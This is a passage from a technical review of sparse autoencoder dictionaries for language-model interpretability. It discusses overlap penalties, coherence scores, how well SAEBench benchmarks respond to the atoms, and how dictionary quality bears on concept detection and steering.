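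Choi and colleagues' similarity penalty applies only to atoms that are active together. It compares each active atom with the most similar other active atom and penalises the pair if their cosine exceeds a set margin. On Pythia-160M with coefficient refitting, the penalty reduced duplicates from 3,191 to zero. Matched cosine between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.81, but duplicates had inflated the higher figure, as they had with CLIP.

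Such a penalty misses near-duplicates that divide the inputs between them and are never active together. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the coefficients from a whole batch. For each atom, it takes the length of the atom's vector of coefficients over the batch, adds the corresponding length for its nearest neighbour, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the two atoms, so the penalty is zero when they are perpendicular.

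For example, suppose a parent feature is active with strength 1 on 100 inputs, and a perpendicular child feature is active with the same strength on four of them. With separate atoms, the coefficients add up to 104. Merging the parent into the child's atom lowers the total to about 102, so an ordinary sparsity penalty favours the merged atom. But the lengths of the atoms' coefficient vectors over the batch add up to √100 + √4 = 12 with separate atoms and √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6 after merging, so the new penalty favours the correct dictionary even before the cosine factor is applied.

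On Gemma-2-2B, this penalty reduced absorption more than OrtSAE did, without worsening reconstruction. When Jin and colleagues removed the cosine factor or applied the penalty to all pairs, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction got worse and the atoms became more similar. They acknowledge that even the selective version may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately close.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses an SAE with general features at the top level and more specific ones below, and penalises overlap only between the top-level features.

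Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises atoms that are sparse sums of a smaller set of directions. As in the earlier Babel example, such an atom can have a small cosine with each of its parts, so a penalty on pairs has little effect on it. A meta-SAE can reconstruct it by activating several atoms at once. Levinson trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises each atom dᵢ by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{s^2}\right),$$

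where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and s sets how sharply the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for an atom that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly.

On GPT-2 Large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between atoms being active by 7.5% and raised an interpretability score by 7.6%. The interpretability gain is better evidence because Levinson used the correlation to choose the settings, but only 51.6% of matched atoms improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. In one case, an atom for the word "too" split into separate atoms for its meanings in "too hot" and "me too". With a penalty about three times as strong, the correlations rose and reconstruction got much worse. Levinson suggests that a strong penalty separates atoms even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. An atom can also be useful even if it breaks down into parts, such as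 an "Einstein" atom that combines "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

### Which dictionaries a coherence score can compare

Coherence scores are most useful for comparing SAEs of the same type and size, trained on the same layer of the same model but with different numbers of active atoms. The model's true features are the same for all of these SAEs, so a steep rise in c_dec as fewer atoms are active probably indicates mixing.

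Differences in c_dec between models mostly reflect their dimensions, d. For random directions, c_dec is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.035 for Pythia-70M and 0.017 for Gemma-2-2B. Dividing by this baseline corrects for the dimension, but not for real differences in how much the two models' features overlap. Layers of one model can also differ in this overlap, so comparing c_dec across them has the same problem.

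Dictionary size matters because a small dictionary cannot include every feature. This is why the minimum of c_dec moved when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 atoms. Adding atoms also raises the nearest-neighbour cosine expected by chance.

The type of SAE can affect overlap for reasons unrelated to the network. Costa and Tolooshams show that an encoder that uses the atoms as its weights and has no offset can produce accurate codes only if atoms that are active together are nearly perpendicular. Separate encoder weights or an offset relax this requirement, so two types of SAE could differ in overlap even if their atoms were equally close to the true features. Training with an overlap penalty creates a similar problem, because the score then partly reflects the penalty's strength.

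## Whether usefulness benchmarks respond to the dictionary

Low coherence or a high matched cosine matters in practice only if dictionaries with that property are more useful. Checking this requires a measure of usefulness that falls when the dictionary gets worse. If good and bad atoms score the same on a benchmark, comparing a dictionary measure with that benchmark can't show whether the measure tracks usefulness.

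Most researchers take their measures of usefulness from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released along with more than 200 trained SAEs.

### How the benchmarks work

In sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues average each coefficient over a text's tokens and train the classifier on only the one, two or five best coefficients. The 35 tasks, which include recognising professions, languages and types of product, each have 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. A later version has 113 tasks based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tunes the classifier more carefully.

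In automated labelling, the language model has to predict which of fourteen passages activate a coefficient. Ten are random and four come from those that activate it. A model that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.7 is no evidence that the label means anything.

Spurious-correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues train it on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it can use gender to tell the professions apart. They find the n atoms that contribute most to a separate gender classifier and set their coefficients to zero. Then they test the first classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

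$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where A is accuracy on the balanced set and the ideal is a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions. It zeroes the atoms most relevant to one profession and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score for that profession is its own classifier's loss minus the average loss of the others. If the "dentist" classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the score for dentists is 0.18.

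SCR and TPP both depend on the atoms. Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so zeroing the coefficients in a group L changes the activation to

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} z_i d_i.$$

Removing a group of features changes the output of a linear classifier with weights w by the sum of −zᵢ⟨w, dᵢ⟩ over the group. If an atom dᵢ is wrong, removing its feature subtracts the wrong vector, even if the coefficient zᵢ is correct.

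SAEBench also includes an editing test called RAVEL. The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some of Tokyo's coefficients into the code for Paris, and pass the resulting reconstruction to the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which coefficients to copy. The score averages how often the intended changes succeed and how often other answers stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

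### Shuffling the atoms

Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its atoms, so that each coefficient multiplied another coefficient's atom. As a second control, he gave the SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the average number of active atoms the same.

| Benchmark | Original | Atoms shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 coefficients | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
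| Sparse probing, 113-task version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 atoms | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 atoms | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automated labelling scores don't respond to the dictionary at all, as expected, since they use only the codes. The scores for random weights also show that little of each scale is informative. A random SAE reaches 0.744 in probing, where guessing would give 0.5, and its labelling score is about what always answering "inactive" would give.

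The SCR and editing scores collapse. The TPP score falls too, but the original TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across three runs, so this drop is less certain than Chanin suggests.

Shuffling doesn't change the set of atoms, so the spark, the coherence and the matched cosine stay exactly the same. The collapse shows that these benchmarks depend on each coefficient being paired with its own atom, but not that they can detect atoms that are somewhat wrong. In the editing test, shuffling also ruins the reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues don't add the error back in that test. This probably explains why the score falls below 0.5.

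### Good reconstruction with few true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether reconstruction depends on the quality of the atoms. Its synthetic data have 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of atoms, and the correct number were active at a time.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (the last of which learns a threshold for each coefficient in its encoder) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. TopK, the fourth type tested, recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data.

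When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of the variance in these data, so an SAE can miss nearly all the rare features without losing much explained variance. Explained variance was therefore about the same for dictionaries with very different numbers of correct atoms.

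### Random and frozen parts

For real activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three kinds that have a random part:

- With a frozen dictionary, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen dictionary, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
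- With a frozen encoder, the weights W stay random, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The frozen dictionaries came in two versions, one with directions sampled uniformly and the other with directions sampled to match the covariance of real activations. Atoms in the second version point more often along directions in which the activations vary, so they carry some information about the activations.

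The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 atoms and 160 active, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 coefficient | Probing, 5 coefficients | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen dictionary, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen dictionary, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
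| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen dictionary and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline does well on everything, and the SAE with truly random atoms falls well behind in editing.

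The soft-frozen result is the most surprising, but its atoms are not as random as the name suggests. The paper calculates that a given feature has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any atom. That rules out an atom with a cosine of 0.8 or more with the feature, but not a partial match. An atom can be 0.8 times its random direction r plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature f:

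$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f.$$

This atom has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature f, so adding one unit of it moves the activation by 0.6 along f. Because there are 2,304 dimensions, it typically moves the activation by only about 0.02 along any unrelated direction. The atom could therefore edit f quite well. Its cosine with f is also within the range of 0.56 to 0.79 that Chanin found for matched cosines in ordinary SAEs on SynthSAEBench.

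Tightening the limit by raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the largest possible learned component from about 0.60 to 0.44 to 0.31. The corresponding editing scores are 0.728, 0.712 and 0.681, and uniform atoms that cannot move score 0.562. The paper describes editing as largely stable under the limit, which is fair for the first three scores given the noise. The drop to 0.562 is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a modest learned component is enough for most of the benefit. One-coefficient probing shows no such decline, with scores of 0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669 in the same order.

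The paper repeats the comparison on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, but even the trained SAEs barely work for editing there, so the similar scores of trained and random dictionaries are not evidence about the atoms. On layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512 and frozen dictionaries score about 0.49, all close to what an edit with no effect would get. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen JumpReLU SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet scored 0.485 in editing, against 0.527 for the trained version. By these layers the model may already have copied the relevant facts to later tokens, where the edit can't reach them.

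The probing comparison tests how well an encoder can learn alongside random atoms. The random encoder's 0.638 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing single entries of the activation. If that is the floor, the matched frozen dictionary keeps about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage. Changing the encoder can make a bigger difference than this. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes the encoder's scoring rule from dot products to cosines, which raises one-coefficient probing from 0.667 to about 0.81 without changing reconstruction quality.

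Automated labelling distinguishes the dictionaries even less well. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90, on a test where half the passages activated the coefficient. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of coefficients still scored above 0.7. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the network being studied. In many settings, SAEs trained on randomised networks received labelling scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. Karvonen and colleagues also found that labelling scores differed only slightly between SAEs from trained and randomised versions of Pythia-1B, but the SAEs from the trained network did much better in sparse probing and SCR.

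### Noise and small differences

A benchmark that uses the atoms may still be too noisy to compare two dictionaries. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same public SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be reliable when each SAE is run only once.

One-coefficient probing needs a gap of 0.035, compared with 0.004 for the version with 113 tasks. The required gap is 0.016 for labelling, 0.031 for SCR with ten atoms and 0.004 for editing. TPP with ten atoms would need a gap of about 0.039, which is more than its average score of 0.025.

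By this standard, a single run of ordinary probing could easily miss the gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the matched frozen dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses three seeds and reports that trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-coefficient probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the two are equal, because a test with three seeds can detect only fairly large differences.

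Chanin also followed four quite different SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error separated them most clearly, followed by the 113-task version of probing. SCR and TPP scores with 500 atoms zeroed got worse as training continued, which he takes as a sign that the metrics are faulty. He is probably right for such large edits, but a falling score does not always mean the metric is wrong. In an early version of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption, the merging of a parent feature into its child's atom, increases with training. An SAE may therefore become worse at isolating some concepts while its reconstruction improves.

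Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds, and found reliable evidence of a difference between the designs in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, two came from the 113-task version of probing, and one was the editing score. On both SCR and TPP at ten atoms, a different design scored best for each seed.

### Agreement with the true dictionary

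Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and scored his 35 SAEs on them. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark score and the matched cosine with the true dictionary. A value of 1 means the two rank the SAEs identically. All the tasks use features common enough that we would expect the SAEs to learn them.

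| Benchmark | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 coefficients) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 atoms) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 atoms) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores correlate fairly well with the quality of the dictionary, even though probing never uses the dictionary. This is consistent with the shuffling test, because training settings that produce better atoms tend to produce better codes too. The correlation could disappear if researchers changed one part without the other, for instance by penalising overlap between atoms or replacing the encoder with a solver. Probing also does little to separate good SAEs from one another, since nearly all of them exceeded 99% accuracy on single features with sixteen coefficients.

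TPP correlated better with dictionary quality on features that the SAEs were too small to learn than on features they were expected to learn. With ten atoms, the correlations were 0.42 and −0.03, respectively. A high TPP score may therefore reflect how features get mixed more than how well the SAE separates them.

SCR has the opposite problem to TPP, because its correlation is good for small edits but reverses for large ones. Even with ten atoms, a perfect SAE with the true directions and codes scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two atoms zeroed to remove the unwanted feature, so zeroing ten or 500 also deletes information that the classifier needs. Better dictionaries may lose more of this information. On other versions of the synthetic data, the ten-atom correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each version had only five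 trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. This makes it hard to choose a benchmark for studying dictionaries, because the most reliable probing benchmark ignores the atoms and two of the three benchmarks that use them are unreliable. The editing score is repeatable, but Chanin could not compare it with a true dictionary because the score requires a real language model.

### Insensitive benchmarks or unimportant directions

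The frozen baselines could do well because the benchmarks are insensitive to the atoms, or because learned directions matter less than researchers assumed. The shuffling test shows that automated labelling and sparse probing scores cannot depend on the atoms, so they provide no evidence about whether the atoms are right. The frozen dictionaries do suggest that an encoder can learn to detect many concepts without good atoms, but the encoder's own weights are still learned directions.

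For editing, the evidence suggests that directions matter. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most of the trained SAE's advantage over an edit with no effect disappeared with random atoms. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a similar pattern when steering a model trained on astronomical data. All fifteen learned dictionaries beat random directions of the same length, which scored 13.4%. But thirteen scored below steering with the difference between two groups' average activations, and changing only the seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points.

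A decisive test needs a direction that is already known to work. Researchers could rotate it gradually towards a random direction while keeping its coefficients fixed, so that no encoder can compensate. If the benchmark score stays the same, the benchmark is insensitive to the direction. If the score falls steadily, but trained and random atoms still score alike on the same task, the learned directions add little there. Such a test is possible on Gemma-2-2B, where a supervised method that learns its own directions reached an editing score of 0.87.

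A detection benchmark can respond to the dictionary only if the codes depend on the atoms, as they do when a sparse solver computes them. Probing those codes on synthetic data should distinguish the true dictionary from a random one. If it does, but trained and random dictionaries score equally on the same test with a language model, the benchmark's insensitivity would no longer be a good explanation for the equal scores.

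## Dictionary metrics and detecting concepts

To detect a concept, a method must give each activation a score that is higher when the concept is present. A dictionary supplies a direction for the concept but no rule for computing the score, so every detection result also depends on the reader that computes it. The simplest reader takes the dot product of the activation with the concept's atom and compares it with a threshold. An SAE's encoder does much the same with its own weights in place of the atom, while a sparse solver uses the whole dictionary to compute the concept's coefficient.

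### Reading a concept from its atom

Suppose an activation x is a sum of atoms with coefficients z, plus some noise e. Its dot product with atom i is

$$\langle d_i, x\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle + \langle d_i, e\rangle.$$

The sum is the interference from other active features that also causes errors in a one-pass encoder.

For example, suppose d₁ stands for legal language, and the atoms for poetry, slang and formal tone have cosines of −0.2, −0.2 and 0.3 with it. Those three atoms are perpendicular to each other, and there is no noise. A comic poem about a trial has legal language at strength 1 and poetry and slang at strength 2 each, so its reading is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. A formal letter with no legal content has formal tone at strength 2, so its reading is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Any threshold low enough to detect legal language in the poem also falsely detects it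 in the letter.

Orthogonal matching pursuit gets both passages right. On the poem, it picks poetry and slang first, and once it has removed their contributions, legal language fits the remainder best. On the letter, it picks formal tone, which leaves no remainder.

A better linear reader would also work here. The vector

$$b = \frac{d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 + 0.2\,d_3 - 0.3\,d_4}{0.83}$$

is perpendicular to the other three atoms and has a dot product of 1 with d₁, so it reads 1 on the poem and 0 on the letter. It points about 24 degrees away from d₁. The best linear reader for a feature is therefore not always the feature's own atom. With more atoms than dimensions, however, no set of readers can cancel all the interference, for the same reason that no one-pass encoder can recover every code.

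### Linear and non-linear reading

The estimate quoted near the start, that a million features with a hundred active need about 920 dimensions for a solver and 20,000 for a linear reader, comes from Barin-Pacela and colleagues. They base it on Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, but that paper proves only growth rates and gives neither number. For n features with k active, a solver needs on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. A linear reader that works for every combination of k features needs at least on the order of

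$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k},$$

and k² log n is enough. With all the unknown constants set to one, these formulas give 921, 20,000 and 138,000.

The theorem behind the 20,000 also doesn't cover this example, because it applies only if the permitted error is above √5 k^(3/2)/√n, which is 2.2 here. Coefficients in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so a reader that always returned zero would have a smaller error than that. With a billion features the condition is easy to meet, and the formulas give about 1,600 and 35,000 dimensions, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of example. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in synthetic tests that the constant in the solver's formula is about 2, with recovery beginning at about 2k log(n/k) dimensions. That is roughly 1,800 for a million features, still well within a layer of 4,096.

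Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear reader does not change the growth rate. Garg and colleagues point out that if a ReLU can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the underlying weighted sum can too. This argument does not apply to TopK.

These are worst-case requirements, and a linear reader does much better on a typical combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features and draws the feature directions at random. Without noise, every reading is then within ε of the true coefficient, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

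$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

This grows with k instead of k². For a million features with a hundred active, an error of at most one half and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 15,000 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' worst-case construction would need more than two million at the same tolerance.

Even 15,000 dimensions is more than most layers have, yet linear probes detect many concepts well, because a probe has to get only one feature right while Vompa's condition covers all million at once. In 4,096 dimensions, a hundred active features of strength 1 cause interference with a typical size of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A threshold of one half is 3.2 times as large, so a reader with that threshold is wrong about any given feature on only 0.07% of activations. Across a million features, though, that is nearly 700 false detections per activation, compared with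 100 features that are actually active. The same reader would look almost perfect on a benchmark that tests one concept at a time but would be useless for listing all the features in an activation.

Weak features are harder to detect. If a feature has a quarter of the others' strength, the AUROC for detecting it drops from almost 1 to about 0.87.

All of this assumes random directions, but related features in a network probably overlap more. That overlap can help a linear reader. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. If their directions are close, each raises the other's reading, usually correctly. The same overlap causes an error on a text about Christmas in July, where the reader has to separate the two.

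### Overlapping atoms can be easy to read

A low mutual coherence guarantees that the atoms can serve as their own readers when few features are active. The converse fails. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ and two further directions, a and b, which are nearly perpendicular to the cᵢ and to each other. They then set

$$\text{feature}_i = c_i + \lambda a, \qquad \text{reader}_i = c_i + \lambda b.$$

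With λ = 3, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, because most of their length lies along a. Each reader has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own feature. Yet reader i has a dot product of about 1 with feature i and close to 0 with all the others, because the shared parts are perpendicular. The coherence theorem guarantees recovery for this dictionary only for single-atom codes, although fixed linear readers can recover all its features at once. The construction still requires enough dimensions to keep the overlaps between the cᵢ small.

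The drawback is that the readers magnify noise about tenfold, because each needs a length of about 10 to return the right coefficient once the features have unit length. Garg and colleagues also prove that if features and readers all have lengths close to 1, reading is accurate only if each reader lines up with its own feature and different features are nearly perpendicular.

An SAE has separate encoder weights, so it can use readers like these. The overlap between each reader and the other features limits linear detection, and no measure computed from the atoms alone includes that overlap. Coherence is more informative about detection when the atoms are also used as the readers.

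### Where c_dec and probing accuracy agree

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested directly whether c_dec, the average absolute cosine between atoms, predicts concept detection in language models. They trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on 500 million tokens, varied the number of active atoms, and scored each SAE on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks.

On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the probing peak near 200 active atoms was closer to the elbow of the c_dec curve, the point below which c_dec rises steeply, than to its minimum. The minimum lay somewhere in the flat stretch above 200, so choosing the SAE with the lowest c_dec would have given too many active atoms for the best probing score. On layer 12, c_dec was lowest at about 200 active atoms for BatchTopK SAEs and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, and probing again did best near the elbow. With many more active atoms, c_dec rose less for JumpReLU SAEs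 than for BatchTopK SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs also had better probing scores.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the correlation is imperfect, especially when many atoms are active. They think c_dec is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where models often lack labelled probing tasks.

c_dec and probing probably agree at the low end because allowing too few active atoms damages both the dictionary, which c_dec measures, and the codes, which probing measures. The agreement doesn't show that less overlap makes concepts easier to detect, since every SAE in these comparisons has its own encoder and shuffling the atoms wouldn't change the probing scores. If that is the cause, a high c_dec can still indicate poor detection, but lowering it by other means, such as an overlap penalty, may not improve detection at all.

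Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested atoms without the encoder, by taking their dot products with training activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They reasoned that atoms mixing several features should give large positive and negative dot products on arbitrary text. The values were widely spread with 10 or 2,000 active atoms and much closer to zero with 200. With 750, most were even closer to zero, but a separate group was above 10. They suspect that 750 is too many for some atoms and too few for others, a problem that an average such as c_dec can hide. This check measures mixing, not whether an atom detects any particular concept.

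### More consistent dictionaries, similar probing scores

Choi and colleagues' solver-based method produced more repeatable results than ordinary SAEs. Across 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, its matched cosine between training runs averaged 0.84 and its code correlation averaged 0.78. These averages are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best type on each measure.

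Probing scores hardly changed. The table shows results for dictionaries of 12,288 atoms with about 128 active. Each cell gives the score with one coefficient, then with five. Language scores are AUROC over 113 tasks, and vision scores are average precision over six image datasets.

| Method | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Small | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.46, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.53 |
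| BatchTopK | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.43, 0.53 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.57 | 0.44, 0.54 |
| Solver-based | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.52, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.50 |

The solver-based method has a clear gain only on CLIP with one coefficient. On the language models, it ties with the best SAEs or falls slightly behind them. The matching-pursuit SAE had a matched cosine between runs comparable to that of the solver-based method on average, but it had the lowest probing scores of all seven methods on both language models, so ranking by matched cosine would have put one of the worst detectors near the top.

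One possible reason is that probing tasks use broad labels, while a more detailed dictionary may split a broad concept across several atoms. In the earlier beer-bottle example, a detector that used only one of the solver-based method's five atoms would miss some of the images that the single ReLU atom covers, even if all five atoms were correct.

Vafaii and colleagues found a gain in concept detection on Gemma-2-2B. Their method also replaces the encoder with repeated inference, and adjusts the dictionary updates so that rare features learn as fast as common ones. With 524,288 atoms, its one-coefficient accuracy was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. Another method with repeated inference but ordinary dictionary updates scored 0.751, so repeated inference does not guarantee better detection. The differences between methods were smaller with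 five coefficients.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification datasets, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 atoms. They trained one classifier on each method's codes and another directly on the activations.

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from a dictionary learned and read with FISTA | 95.79% |
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 94.63% |
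| Raw activations | 95.62% |

FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six, but its average lead across three seeds was only 0.17 points. On Pythia-70M, the SAE and the raw activations both averaged 92.21%, and FISTA averaged 92.38%.

The lead over the SAE is consistent, but the dictionary and the reader changed together, so it could come from either. Running FISTA on the TopK dictionary and training an encoder for the other dictionary would separate the two effects. The classifier also makes the atoms matter less. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that it can use combinations of features, so it may still give the right answer when a code spreads a concept over several wrong atoms. The strong result for raw activations is expected from the single-concept calculation, since linear reading already does well when a task involves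 one concept at a time.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a more closely matched comparison, in which only the training objective changes. Its two SAEs for Pythia-160M have the same number of atoms, almost exactly the same number active, and reconstruction errors within about 0.3% of each other. When probes used five coefficients, the SAE with the new objective had a lower average AUROC in all ten repetitions, by 0.001 to 0.007. It did better on 29 of 60 families of concepts, about as many as expected by chance. This is a single pair, and each SAE still has its own encoder, but the result suggests that changing the objective may make little difference to detection.

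### Supervised detectors

Researchers with labelled examples can build a detector without a dictionary. *AxBench* (2025) compares such detectors with SAE features on passages labelled for 500 concepts. DiffMean, one of the simplest, uses as its direction the average activation on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it. The three best detectors were a linear probe, DiffMean and a trained intervention called ReFT-r1, with no significant difference between them.

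SAE features did significantly worse than five supervised methods in the standard version of the test. A variant called SAE-A, which uses labelled passages to choose the feature for each concept, did significantly better than the standard version and came much closer to the best methods. The choice of feature is therefore also part of the reader, because a dictionary can contain a good atom for a concept and still score badly if the method uses a different one.

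*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives newer results on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The average AUROC is 0.911 for SAE-A, 0.946 for both DiffMean and the linear probe, and 0.965 for ReFT-r1. The paper's own method divides the space of activations into regions instead of learning directions. It reaches 0.937 with about a thousandth of the data that the SAE needed, using 144 labelled texts to choose one region per concept. Good detection therefore doesn't require a dictionary of sparse, additive directions. Measures such as coherence or restricted isometry don't apply to a set of regions.

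The remaining gap between SAE-A and DiffMean may arise because the dictionary has no atom for the concept, the atom points in the wrong direction, or the encoder reads a good atom badly. DiffMean is also a single direction, so reading both it and the SAE's chosen atom with a plain dot product would remove the encoder from the comparison. Even then, a low score for the atom would not prove that it is wrong, because the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the feature's own direction.

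### Holding the reader fixed

The clearest evidence that dictionary quality affects detection comes from synthetic data, on which Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the same type of solver with different dictionaries. The task was to decide whether a particular feature's strength was above 0.5. The training data left out certain combinations of features, and the test data contained only those combinations. They used the same kind of classifier on every method's codes.

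With the true dictionary, FISTA had an accuracy of about 0.97 at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned from the data, its accuracy was about 0.92 for up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations, but it was less accurate than the probe for the largest dictionaries. At 5,000 features, the learned atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, no better than in the SAEs. In this setting, a higher matched cosine with the true dictionary was associated with better detection.

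Unfamiliar combinations are important to the test because a linear probe can learn to rely on the other features that usually appear with a feature, much as the deeper encoder did in the earlier three-feature example, and then fail when the feature appears without them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. The probing results on Gemma-2-2B therefore don't cover the situation where a good dictionary should help most.

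A fixed-reader test on a language model would also have to specify a solver. Vompa trained SAEs with two kinds of iterative reader, one based on matching pursuit and one that updates all the coefficients together and keeps the largest. Compared with TopK, both reduced the harm done by replacing CLIP's activations with reconstructions by roughly half or more. On the language model Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit reduced the harm by more than half, but the other reader increased it in two of three settings. Vompa attributes this to a few very large coefficients in the language model's codes, which matching pursuit can subtract before it looks for smaller ones. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so the results don't isolate the reader's effect, but they suggest that changing the solver could reverse the ranking of two dictionaries.

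## Dictionary metrics and editing behaviour

Researchers also use atoms to change what a model does. The simplest such edit, steering, adds a multiple of one atom to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_i.$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the edit. The formula contains no encoder, so if two atoms have different effects at the same α, the difference comes from their directions. Removing a feature tests an atom less cleanly, because it means subtracting zᵢdᵢ, and zᵢ has to come from an encoder or a solver. If the encoder misses the feature, the edit does nothing, however good the atom is. A plain dot product is not a safe way to get zᵢ. The formal letter in the earlier detection example had a reading of 0.6 for legal language although it had no legal content, and subtracting 0.6 times the legal atom would make the letter slightly less formal.

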